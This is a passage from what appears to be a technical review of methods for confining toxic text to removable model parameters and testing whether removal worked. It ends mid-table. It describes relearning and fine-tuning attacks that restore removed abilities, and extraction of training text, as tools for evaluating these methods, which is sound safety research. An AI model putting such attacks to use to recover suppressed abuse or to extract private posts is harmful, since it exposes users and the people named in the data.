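The groups of experts that form are useful on their own. When EMO kept only the quarter of its experts most relevant to a subject, it lost about 1 percentage point on tests of that subject, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10. A single worked example was enough to identify the right experts. In principle, a developer could show EMO some abusive posts, see which experts process them, and delete those experts from the public version.

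Deleting experts from EMO would be a less reliable switch than FlexOlmo's. The EMO experiments kept the experts a task needs and measured how well they worked, which doesn't show what the model can still do after unwanted experts are deleted. Every document also trains EMO's attention layers and one expert that is always active, so deleting other experts can't guarantee the removal of what the model learned from toxic documents. The expert groups that emerged follow subjects such as mathematics and code, so an abusive post about football might well use the same experts as a polite one, leaving no toxic group to delete.

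### Whether anyone has built a toxic module

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a module on toxic text, used it to improve toxicity classification and then unplugged it. FlexOlmo has a Reddit module, but it probably learned very little about abuse because its data was heavily cleaned. Shi and colleagues excluded posts marked as adult content and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums, and kept only 151 forums with academically relevant posts. They then had another language model rewrite the posts as academic exam questions.

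Morrison and colleagues trained a safety module that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Adding it raised the average safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. The module is closer to the opposite of a toxic module, since an operator would keep it in the public version and might leave it out for researchers.

The nearest precedent is a small add-on module in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023). The researchers trained it on another team's dataset, which pairs toxic comments from CivilComments with matching instructions written by ChatGPT. They then gave the model 200 instructions, half of them toxic, and counted replies that a toxicity classifier scored above 0.8. With the toxic module, 49% of replies were toxic, compared with 12.5% for a module trained on ordinary instructions, so a small module can hold a strong tendency to write abuse. But the researchers built it to subtract its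 weights from those of the ordinary module, hoping to make that module less toxic, and did not use it to classify anything. The toxic anti-expert in DExperts has a similar purpose but is a separate model.

In the missing experiment, a developer would filter the public data for toxicity, pretrain a model on what remained, and train a module on the text that the filter removed. The experiment would mainly test whether the model recognises unfamiliar or disguised abuse better with the module than without it, for example on DynaHate, where strict filtering hurt performance most. The off position needs less testing because, with a single module and no router tuning, it is just the filtered public model. That model would still write some abuse, as Longpre and colleagues' heavily filtered models did.

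The experiment should also test a simpler alternative, in which a developer copies the filtered model, continues training the whole copy on the toxic text and gives it only to moderators. The public model would stay just as clean as it would with a module, because its weights would never change. If the developer needs only these two versions, a FlexOlmo module would mainly save storage, since it adds 4.3 billion parameters instead of 7.3 billion. It might also preserve more of the model's other abilities, since FlexOlmo's code expert on its own scored far below the public model on general tests. The stronger reason to use modules is that a developer may want to switch several datasets, including the toxic text, on and off in different combinations.

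## Confining one kind of content to removable parameters

FlexOlmo keeps datasets apart by training each module separately, so the developer must decide in advance which documents go into which module. Any abuse that the classifier misses becomes part of the public model. Other methods train one network on all the data and control which parameters each piece of text can change. The operator later deletes the parameters trained on the toxic text. These methods handle missing labels better, because unlabelled toxic text can still train mainly the parameters that the operator will delete.

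Researchers have tried these methods on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, the Spanish language and the topics of children's stories, but apparently not on toxic text. We can therefore only infer how well the methods would confine it.

### Gradient routing

In the forward pass of each training step, the network predicts the next token. In the backward pass, backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers and computes how much each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed changing only the backward pass, by giving each piece of training text a mask that determines which parts of the network can learn from it.

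Suppose that part of a layer produces the output a. With a mask value of m, the network passes on

x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. It only multiplies the gradient that flows back through this point by m. If m is 1, the weights behind a learn normally, and if m is 0, they learn nothing through this path.

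Cloud and colleagues showed that routing a single word can confine a wider concept. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Whenever the next word was "California", the model's middle layers could learn only through one number in the vector that carries information from layer to layer. After training, the words most closely tied to that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the researchers had routed only "California". Increasing that number made the model write about California.

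Cloud and colleagues then used routing to remove a topic from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, about a fifth of the stories. They added extra neurons to some layers and, on selected words in the forget stories, lowered the learning rate of the original neurons. Sometimes they set the rate below zero, which makes those neurons worse at predicting the word. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage. They found that when only some of the forget stories had labels, routing removed the topic more effectively than filtering out the labelled stories and retraining.

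### Separate rules for forget, retain and unlabelled text

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined gradient routing into Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer as removable parameters and treat the rest of the network as permanent. Training follows different rules for three groups of text:

| Text | Removable parameters | Permanent parameters |
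|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | active and updated | active but not updated |
| Labelled as retain data | set to zero, not updated | active and updated |
| Unlabelled | active and updated | active and updated |

The rule for forget data keeps what the model learns from it out of the permanent parameters, while the rule for retain data prepares the model to work after the removable parameters are deleted. If the removable parameters were active on all ordinary text, the rest of the network would come to depend on them, and deleting them would damage the public version. Setting them to zero on some of that text trains the permanent parameters to work without them.

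SGTM computes all the gradients normally and then discards those for the permanent parameters. An older method by Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients partway through the network, which distorts the gradients for earlier layers and still lets forget data change some permanent weights. In a comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained with the older method finished at about the level a filtered model reached after a fifth of its training.

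For the main Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the removable part was 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. A tenth of the other articles followed the retain rule and the rest were unlabelled. The researchers also trained two models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

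The comparison between models uses a *compute penalty*, calculated from each model's loss. An ordinary model's loss falls with the amount of training computation, C, roughly as α · C^(−β), so every loss corresponds to some amount of computation. A penalty of 6% means that the model predicts a type of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 6% less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology text.

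| Articles tested | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out | SGTM after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

SGTM carries a penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues give as both 5% and 6%. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the same total computation on fewer subjects.

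SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and SGTM seems to have kept part of it out of the permanent parameters. But it also damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects much more than the narrow filter did. For toxic text, the equivalent would be reports of hate crimes, novels with abusive characters and discussions of racism.

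A switchable model also has to perform well with the content on, and SGTM's default settings do poorly there. Before deletion, the full model had a penalty of 85% on biology because very few parameters could learn from the biology articles. It did only as well on the subject as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by using four times as many removable feed-forward units and letting biology text also update the input embeddings and part of each feed-forward block. With these changes, deletion still raised the penalty to 88%. A moderation team would probably need this second configuration, because a model that has barely learned from abuse is unlikely to classify it well.

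Unlike basic FlexOlmo, neither configuration guarantees that deletion removes every trace of the forget data. Some trace can remain even if every label is correct, because unlabelled text trains all the parameters together, and the permanent ones adjust to whatever the removable ones have learned from that data.

### How unlabelled examples collect in the right place

Cloud and colleagues use the term *absorption* for the tendency of unlabelled forget examples to train mainly the designated parameters. Shilov and colleagues measured it with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget data and leaving some of it unlabelled. They defined leakage as

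leakage = (Spanish tokens that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens).

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removable parameters were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

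Absorption seems to reinforce itself. Labelled Spanish stories first teach the removable parameters some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and confirmed that unlabelled Spanish stories then produce larger updates to those parameters than English stories do. However, the permanent parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

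The option to leave some data unlabelled is useful for toxic text because people disagree about what is toxic and no classifier finds all of it. With SGTM, a developer could label posts that nearly all raters call abusive as forget data, label posts that nearly all call harmless as retain data, and leave disputed posts unlabelled. With filtering, the developer has to decide whether to keep or remove every post.

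But the Spanish experiment tested an easier problem than handling disputed labels, because whether a story is in Spanish doesn't depend on its label. The researchers also removed labels at random, so the unlabelled stories resembled the labelled ones. A toxicity classifier is more likely to miss coded or politely worded abuse, which looks different from the abuse it catches, so the removable parameters may not absorb much of it.

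Absorption could also spread a bias in the labels. Suppose annotators wrongly mark many posts in African-American English as abusive. The removable parameters would learn the dialect along with the abuse, and unlabelled posts in the dialect might then train those parameters too. The public version would lose what it learned from all these posts, whereas filtering would have removed only the labelled ones. Shilov and colleagues tested false alarms by wrongly marking some English stories as Spanish, and models trained with SGTM predicted English worse than models trained on filtered data at most error rates. But they also chose those stories at random, so the test doesn't cover a bias against one dialect.

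### Several removable modules in one model

An operator may want to switch toxic text and other kinds of content separately. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each layer has a core feed-forward block of normal size and a small auxiliary module for each kind of restricted content. If h is the vector that enters the layer's feed-forward part, the output is

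h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h).

E₁ is the core block, and m₁ is always 1. Every other Eᵢ is a module, which the operator includes by setting mᵢ to 1 or leaves out by setting it to 0. GRAM adds up the modules' outputs without a router to choose among them, so, unlike in FlexOlmo, leaving one module out doesn't change the weights of the others within the layer.

During training, text for a module always activates and updates that module, and the core is active too. Three settings control how strictly the model separates the two. The first two are probabilities and the third is a multiplier:

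- *Auxiliary spread* is the probability that a batch of text for a module also updates the core and the other shared parameters, such as the attention layers.
- *Core robustness* is the probability that a randomly chosen module is active while the model trains on general text.
- *Auxiliary factor* sets how often the model trains on a module's text. At 3, the text appears three times as often as it otherwise would.

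Roland and colleagues measure the result with a *compute ratio*. Let B be an ordinary model trained on all the data, and let t(ℓ) be the training step at which B reached a loss of ℓ, according to a curve fitted to its training. For a model M and dataset D,

compute ratio = t(L(M, D)) / t(L(B, D)).

A ratio of 0.6 means that M predicts the dataset as well as B did after 60% of its training, a compute penalty of 40%. The ratio should be near 1 for included content and low for excluded content.

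In tests on children's stories, raising the auxiliary spread setting from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for included topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for excluded topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The core robustness setting works best at moderate values. At 0, the core's ratio was 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. At 1, the core had always trained with some module active, and its ratio fell to 0.79 without one.

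In the main experiment the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half the batches of restricted text also trained the shared parameters. Deleting a module can't undo that training, so a public chatbot needs a low spread. A version for moderators benefits from a high one.

For that experiment, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens in each of four restricted areas: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters. The researchers tested five profiles, one with no modules and four with a single module each, and compared them with five filtered models, each trained separately.

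GRAM came close to the filtered models on general text, included content and excluded content. The filtered models needed five full training runs, while GRAM used the computation of one. With only two versions, one for moderators and one for the public, GRAM would use half as much computation as filtering.

The advantage grows if moderators want several switches, such as one each for threats, racist abuse and sexual harassment. All four modules kept working when Roland and colleagues switched them on together, although the model had never trained that way. When they increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 in the children's stories, the ratio for included topics stayed at about 0.9, while the ratio for excluded topics varied between 0.65 and 0.74 and rose modestly with the number of modules.

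The researchers also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and tested the profile with only virology switched on. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and both methods excluded the other three areas more effectively as the models grew. The evidence is weakest at the largest sizes, because they trained only one model of each type at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The virology result for the largest GRAM model also did not fit the trend, which they attribute to that model's settings.

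Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more specialised knowledge that the general data lacks. If this is right, toxic text might not follow the same trend, because a larger model could learn more about insults, sarcasm and contempt from ordinary novels and news, even if all the labelled abuse trained only the module.

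GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the labels were missing. In this test of 400-million-parameter models, unlabelled text activated and updated the core and every module, while the filtered model had to treat all unlabelled text as general text. With all modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted areas was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly. They had to shrink the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size, so the settings that suit complete labels may not suit incomplete ones. As in the Spanish experiment, the missing labels were not concentrated in any particular kind of example.

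### LoRA adapters as a simpler alternative

A developer could get a similar switch by training a model on general text only, freezing it, and training a small LoRA adapter on each kind of restricted content. Roland and colleagues compared this approach with GRAM, with the same total computation for each. They mixed general text into the adapters' training so that the adapted model would not lose its other abilities.

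In the 800-million-parameter experiment, adapters and GRAM performed about equally well. On the children's stories, they differed more:

| Method | General stories | Included topics | Excluded topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The adapters gave the lowest ratio for excluded topics, but their base model was also weaker on general stories, partly because adapter training used part of the fixed compute budget. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on excluded topics, because the stories are so similar.

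If toxic text is the only content to be switched on and off, and all of it is labelled, adapters look like the better choice because removing the adapter restores a base model that never trained on the labelled abuse, as in basic FlexOlmo. With GRAM, some of what the model learned from that text remains in the shared parameters.

GRAM handles missing labels and multiple switches better than the adapters do. With half the labels missing, the adapters' base model was trained on the unlabelled restricted text and scored 0.85 on it, no better than the filtered model. Performance also generally fell when Roland and colleagues added several adapters together. The difference seems to come from how the parameters are trained, since in smaller tests GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters in place of its usual modules.

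The amount of toxic text could also matter. Each restricted area made up only 0.25% of the data, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that such small amounts suit LoRA. But in the web collection that Longpre and colleagues filtered, 14% of documents scored above 0.7 for toxicity. A small adapter may be unable to learn everything useful from that much text, so a developer might need a larger module or a second full model.

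### Moving content out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch, which few moderation teams could afford. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe a method for models that have already learned the unwanted content. REX, short for Relocating into Removable Experts, works on a finished mixture of experts in four steps:

1. The developer counts how often each expert processes hazardous text and how often it processes general text. In every layer, the developer copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals. The copies are the new, removable experts.
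2. The developer trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. General text can't use the new experts at this stage, so the originals learn to manage without them and gradually lose the hazardous knowledge.
3. Two extra terms in the loss train the router during this stage. One sends more of the hazardous tokens to the new experts, and the other keeps general tokens away from them.
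4. The developer deletes the new experts and cleans up what remains with an existing unlearning method. The cleanup pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on general text nearly unchanged.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, separately for biology and cybersecurity. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The biology results for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, were:

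| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| REX, new experts included | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Original with cleanup only | 41.6% | 81.8% |

The second and third rows show the model with the switch on and off. They differ only in the new experts, which bring the biology score back from 32.4% to 80.8%, so the new experts must hold most of what the full version needs to answer the questions. As a check, the researchers deleted experts from another model. Deleting the new experts lowered its biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%.

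But deletion alone left Qwen3.5 with a biology score of 62.9%, because much of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and the shared parameters. The cleanup lowered the score by another 30.5 points, though this further drop is closer to suppression than to removal. Cleanup without REX lowered the score to 41.6% at best and did less harm to general knowledge. REX's stronger advantage is that its effect lasts better when someone fine-tunes the model later.

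Comparing only the on and off positions understates the side effects. Deleting the new experts lowered the general knowledge score by 2.9 points, which left it 5.2 points below the original model's. In the biology experiments, 57% to 75% of the fall across the three models came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the test. As with SGTM, the legitimate subjects closest to the unwanted content lost the most.

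The least favourable result came from removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters. Deleting the new experts lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions by 9.5 points, from 38.9% to 29.4%, but it lowered the score on arithmetic word problems by the same amount, from 63.1% to 53.6%. The original model had scored 71.4% on the arithmetic problems. Later fine-tuning narrowed the arithmetic gap between the versions with and without the new experts to 2.2 points. The large drop in arithmetic was an exception, as the median change across 48 comparisons of general ability was 0.6 points, but it shows that the new experts can take over an apparently unrelated skill.

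REX would be attractive for toxic text because a moderation team could start from an existing open model. But Jin and colleagues used educational web pages as their general text, which are easy to tell apart from specialised material on biological hazards or hacking. If a team compared abusive posts with educational pages, the new experts might learn informal language as much as abuse, and removing them would make the public version worse at ordinary conversation. To prevent this, the general text would have to include polite posts from the same forums, and news reports and fiction that contain slurs. Abusive and harmless text would then use more similar experts, which would make the two harder to separate.

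### Whether toxicity can be confined like a subject

Virology has many technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere. When Roland and colleagues deleted a GRAM module, most of the increase in per-token loss fell on a small set of words specific to that module's subject. A toxic module might similarly learn slurs and the jargon of hostile forums. But many insults, such as "nobody would miss you", contain only ordinary words that the public model needs.

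Court reports, novels and counter-speech (replies that condemn abuse) can also contain the most toxic words. They differ from abuse in who is speaking and why, which a model often has to infer from sentences elsewhere in the document. A mask that routes every slur to the removable parameters would treat them all as abuse.

The Spanish experiment is some evidence that SGTM can isolate content that isn't defined by its topic, since it separated English and Spanish stories that covered the same topics. But Spanish has its own vocabulary and grammar, so almost every word shows which language a story is in. Abusive text in English contains far fewer clues of that kind.

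Harmful and harmless content overlap even in technical subjects. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why a model represents some harmful and harmless tasks similarly, such as finding a software flaw to exploit it and finding one to repair it. The tasks use the same words and grammar. The model's early and middle layers process them in much the same way, and the differences appear mainly in later layers. Unrelated concepts also often share the same neurons. All three reasons seem to apply at least as strongly to a threat and a news report that quotes it.

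Ronchetti's own method finds the directions in which a model's activations vary on harmless requests, then changes the weights only along directions at right angles to them. It preserved 100% accuracy on the matched harmless requests in two models. Compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in a small Qwen model, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in a small Gemma model, which left most of the unwanted behaviour in place.

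Studies of simpler models point to the same trade-off. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* derives when linear and logistic regression suffer collateral forgetting, which is damage to examples that a retrained model would still handle correctly. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes an image classifier that had to forget one class within a larger group, such as bees among insects. When the researchers protected the similar classes from the start, the classifier forgot less and still recognised 7% of the training images it was meant to forget. The effect was small, but it could be larger for toxic text, because an insult and a quotation of it are harder to tell apart than different insects.

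The California experiment suggests a risk in using this method on toxic text. Routing one state's name also captured the names of other states. If a developer routed slurs, the removable parameters might usefully absorb insults missing from the list, but they might also absorb the names of the groups that the slurs target. Deleting those parameters could then make the public model worse at writing about these groups, as filtering did in Welbl and colleagues' experiments.

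SGTM's retain rule offers a partial remedy. The developer could collect quotations, replies that condemn abuse, fiction, and posts in minority dialects, and train on them with the removable parameters set to zero. The permanent parameters would have to learn to predict this text, including its slurs. This would preserve the public model's understanding of such text, but it would also teach the model to write slurs in those contexts, and a user might get abuse from it by asking for a story. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

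A toxic module would therefore probably hold the vocabulary and habits of openly abusive forums better than contempt expressed in ordinary language. To test this, researchers would need to measure the loss with the module on and off, separately for direct abuse, politely worded abuse, quotations, counter-speech, fiction and each dialect. An average over all toxic text could look good because slurs had become hard to predict, even if the public model could still write polite abuse and could no longer follow a victim's account of harassment.

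## Testing whether the content is really off

The easiest way to check a public chatbot is to collect many of its answers and count the toxic ones. The count shows how often users are likely to see abuse, but a tester can't use it to tell whether the model lacks the toxic text or learned it and suppresses it. Finding that out requires the model's weights, and the most informative tests involve training the model further.

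### What a clean sample of answers can show

Suppose that a chatbot gives a toxic answer with probability p and that a tester collects n independent answers. The chance that none of them is toxic is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 2,000 clean answers, the upper bound on the rate of toxic answers is about 0.15%. A service that gives ten million answers could therefore produce up to 15,000 toxic ones. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million clean answers in a row.

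The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but often they aren't. Many tests draw 25 continuations from each prompt, so 2,000 answers may come from only 80 prompts. If certain prompts reliably lead to abuse, the tester has 80 chances to find one, and the upper bound on the share of such prompts is 3.7%. The prompts also have to resemble what users send. Clean answers to polite questions give no upper bound on how often the chatbot writes abuse when someone pastes in a hostile post and asks for a reply.

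Mistakes by the automatic scorer matter more when abuse is rare. If the scorer catches only 80% of toxic answers, the upper bound on the toxic rate after 2,000 clean answers rises from 0.15% to 0.19%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 0.1% of answers are toxic and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 2 toxic answers and 20 false alarms, so people would have to read every answer the scorer flags.

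The tester should compare the chatbot's rate of toxic answers with that of a reference model retrained without the toxic text, rather than with zero, because the reference would still write some abuse, as Longpre and colleagues' filtered models did. This comparison takes large samples. Suppose the reference gives 20 toxic answers in 2,000 and the chatbot gives 40. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 1.75 points. The tester could conclude that the chatbot is worse, but couldn't say precisely by how much.

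### Comparing the model with a retrained reference

A tester who has the model's weights can compare its next-token loss on toxic text with the reference model's, as Gururangan and colleagues did for each source in DEMix. This is more sensitive than counting toxic answers because the loss depends on the probability of every word in the test text, while a count covers only the words the model happens to write.

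Some designs already have a reference model. For a FlexOlmo model with one toxic module and an untuned router, the reference is the public model from before the module was added, and the tester can check that the weights are identical. SGTM and GRAM confine content to certain parameters while one network trains on everything, so someone has to train a filtered model for comparison. At full size, this would take about as much compute as the run that the method was meant to save. A developer could instead make the comparison on small models of several sizes, as Roland and colleagues did, and check whether the gap from the filtered model stays small as the models grow.

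A model can have a high loss on toxic text and still retain some information about where toxic words occur. Suppose that, with the toxic module off, a model gives a slur a probability of 1 in 10 million in a recipe and 1 in 100,000 in an abusive post. The loss on the slur in the abusive post is high, at 11.5, but the slur's probability is still a hundred times higher there than in the recipe. Raising the slur's score by the same amount in every context would restore much of the lost ability.

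Shilov and colleagues fitted a correction to the model's token scores before measuring the loss. The correction lowers losses that are high only because deletion made the relevant words extremely improbable. They also examined the losses on individual tokens, since a few very large ones could raise the average while most of the subject stayed easy to predict. After SGTM, losses were moderately higher across many biology tokens. A tester should also check individual tokens for abuse, where a few slurs could easily dominate the average.

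Even a close match doesn't prove removal, because a developer could take a model that has learned the toxic text and keep adjusting it until its loss equals the reference model's.

### What probes can and cannot show

A tester can look inside the network by training a linear probe on one layer's activations and measuring how well it recognises toxic text.

A probe can be accurate even when the switch has worked. Welbl and colleagues' simple classifier did only slightly worse on their most heavily filtered model than on the unfiltered one. Anger, swearing and criticism appear in text that few people would call toxic. If a model represents them well, a probe can rely largely on those representations to detect toxicity, whether or not the model is likely to write abuse.

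A developer may even want the model to keep recognizing the unwanted text. The SLUNG and pruning experiments suggest that a model can do this while producing much less of that text. All of the models in those experiments could still produce some, so the results are indirect evidence about a model that can't produce any.

The difference in the probe's AUC between the public model and the retrained reference is more useful. If the AUC is 85% on both, the switch has left no extra information that this probe can read. If it is 92% on the public model and 85% on the reference, some of what the model learned from the toxic text probably remains. The tester should also fit a classifier to simple word counts, because a probe with enough labelled examples can learn a list of slurs from those examples alone.

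A probe's low accuracy is weak evidence of removal, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The cleanup step in REX, for example, uses representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on the data it is meant to forget. When Jin and colleagues applied RMU to two 40-layer models, they changed only layers 7 to 9. A probe on layer 9 might detect little, even if most of what the model had learned remained elsewhere in the network.

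### Extracting the training text

Extraction tests measure how much of its training text a model can reproduce. Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo on its mathematics data by giving it the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and having it write 256 more, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. To check that the test worked, they also ran it on a model they had trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and extracted 60% of the documents.

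| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, no mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Dense model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |

The public model's rate is above zero because some openings have only one likely continuation, which a model can produce without having seen the document. FlexOlmo's rate is 0.6 percentage points higher, or about 60 more documents in 10,000. Shi and colleagues think this is probably an upper bound for the other datasets, because the mathematics data was the smallest and its module trained on it three times. They don't give a rate for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module deleted, which would test the switch directly. In the basic design, that rate should be close to the public model's 0.1%.

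For toxic text, extraction matters most to people who appear in the data, such as someone whose address a hostile forum published. If a tester extracts none of 10,000 posts, the 95% upper bound on the share that can be extracted is 0.03%, or up to 300 posts in a million. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private or sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect the weights.

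A low extraction rate is little evidence that a model can't write abuse, because a model can produce new insults without copying old ones. The extraction test would also need changes to suit forum posts. Many posts are shorter than 32 tokens, and some jokes and insults appear on so many websites that a model could complete them without ever seeing the forum.

### How quickly the ability returns

A relearning test is stronger because it can reveal an ability the model doesn't currently show. The tester trains the model on the forget data and records how much it takes to restore the original performance. If the model merely suppresses the content, a small amount should be enough.

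Shilov and colleagues ran this test on the models from which they had tried to remove biology. They fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the loss on biology fell to the level of a model trained on everything. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
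| Biology and related subjects filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data had about 137 million tokens of biology. RMU's effect disappeared after about a tenth of that amount, while the effects of SGTM and the stricter filter lasted for about two thirds of it, or 92 million tokens. Without the filtered models for comparison, no one could tell whether 92 million tokens is a lot or a little.

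SGTM had also made the model slightly worse at everything, which could slow its relearning of any subject. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their general loss was as high as SGTM's. Late in fine-tuning, SGTM's curve converged with that of the model whose filter had removed only the biology articles. SGTM therefore seems about as durable as ordinary filtering, and its small advantage over the narrower filter may come partly from this overall decline in performance.

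Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with much less data. They fine-tuned their 800-million-parameter models on 512 passages from each excluded area, about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the text the original model was trained on in that area. They repeated the passages up to 200 times and kept the version that best predicted new text. GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the data it should forget.

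Their smaller test on children's stories used 128 stories from each excluded topic and 75 training steps. The results are compute ratios, where 1 means that the model predicts the excluded topics as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.69 | 0.77 |
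| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and the filtered models improved by the same amount, as expected if GRAM's deleted modules held most of what the model had learned about those topics. MaxEnt returned almost to the starting point.

GRAM's result depends on the auxiliary spread, which sets how often restricted text also trains the shared parameters. After fine-tuning, the ratio for excluded topics was 0.97 at a spread of 1 and 0.78 at a spread of 0.

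Roland and colleagues describe their test as simulating a limited adversary, and acknowledge that more data or computation would partly restore even a filtered model. The test is also weaker for larger models because its budget is fixed at 0.5 million tokens. That is about a fifth of what the smallest model in their scaling experiment was trained on in each area, but only about 0.2% of what the largest was trained on. The larger models' greater resistance is therefore partly due to the test's design.

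### Whether fine-tuning reveals old knowledge or adds new

Relearning tests are awkward because the tester trains the model on the same kind of material that the test is meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might produce this material afterwards. The removal may have failed, or the model may have learned the material during the test.

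The retrained reference helps separate them, because it has to learn the material from scratch. Another approach is to fine-tune the model on some of the missing facts and ask it about different ones. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an attacker some of the facts an unlearning method was supposed to have removed. The attacker fine-tuned the model on these facts and tested it on others from the same collection, chosen so that no one could guess them from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so most of that information must have stayed in the weights.

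This method is harder to apply to abuse. If a model trained on insults about one group starts to insult another, it may simply have learned to be insulting. A tester would need material closer to separate facts, such as the meanings of coded slurs that appear only in the toxic dataset. The tester could teach the model half of the slurs and ask it to explain the other half. A higher score than the reference's on the second half would show that the model had kept what it learned about them.

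Deeb and Roger also suggest that unlearning may look more robust when the model learned the removed information in a late round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. A quick experiment that fine-tunes a finished model on abusive text and then tries to remove it could therefore overstate how well a switch for pretraining data would work.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* points out that multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing could lead to different conclusions about the same model. For toxic text, a tester should use both, because a model that can't explain a slur might still write it, and vice versa.

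### Ordinary fine-tuning after deletion

A public model may also regain an ability by accident, because developers and users often fine-tune models for harmless purposes. Jin and colleagues tested this for REX, which moves unwanted knowledge in a finished model into new experts that the developer can delete. They fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life sciences, and then measured its accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

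| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
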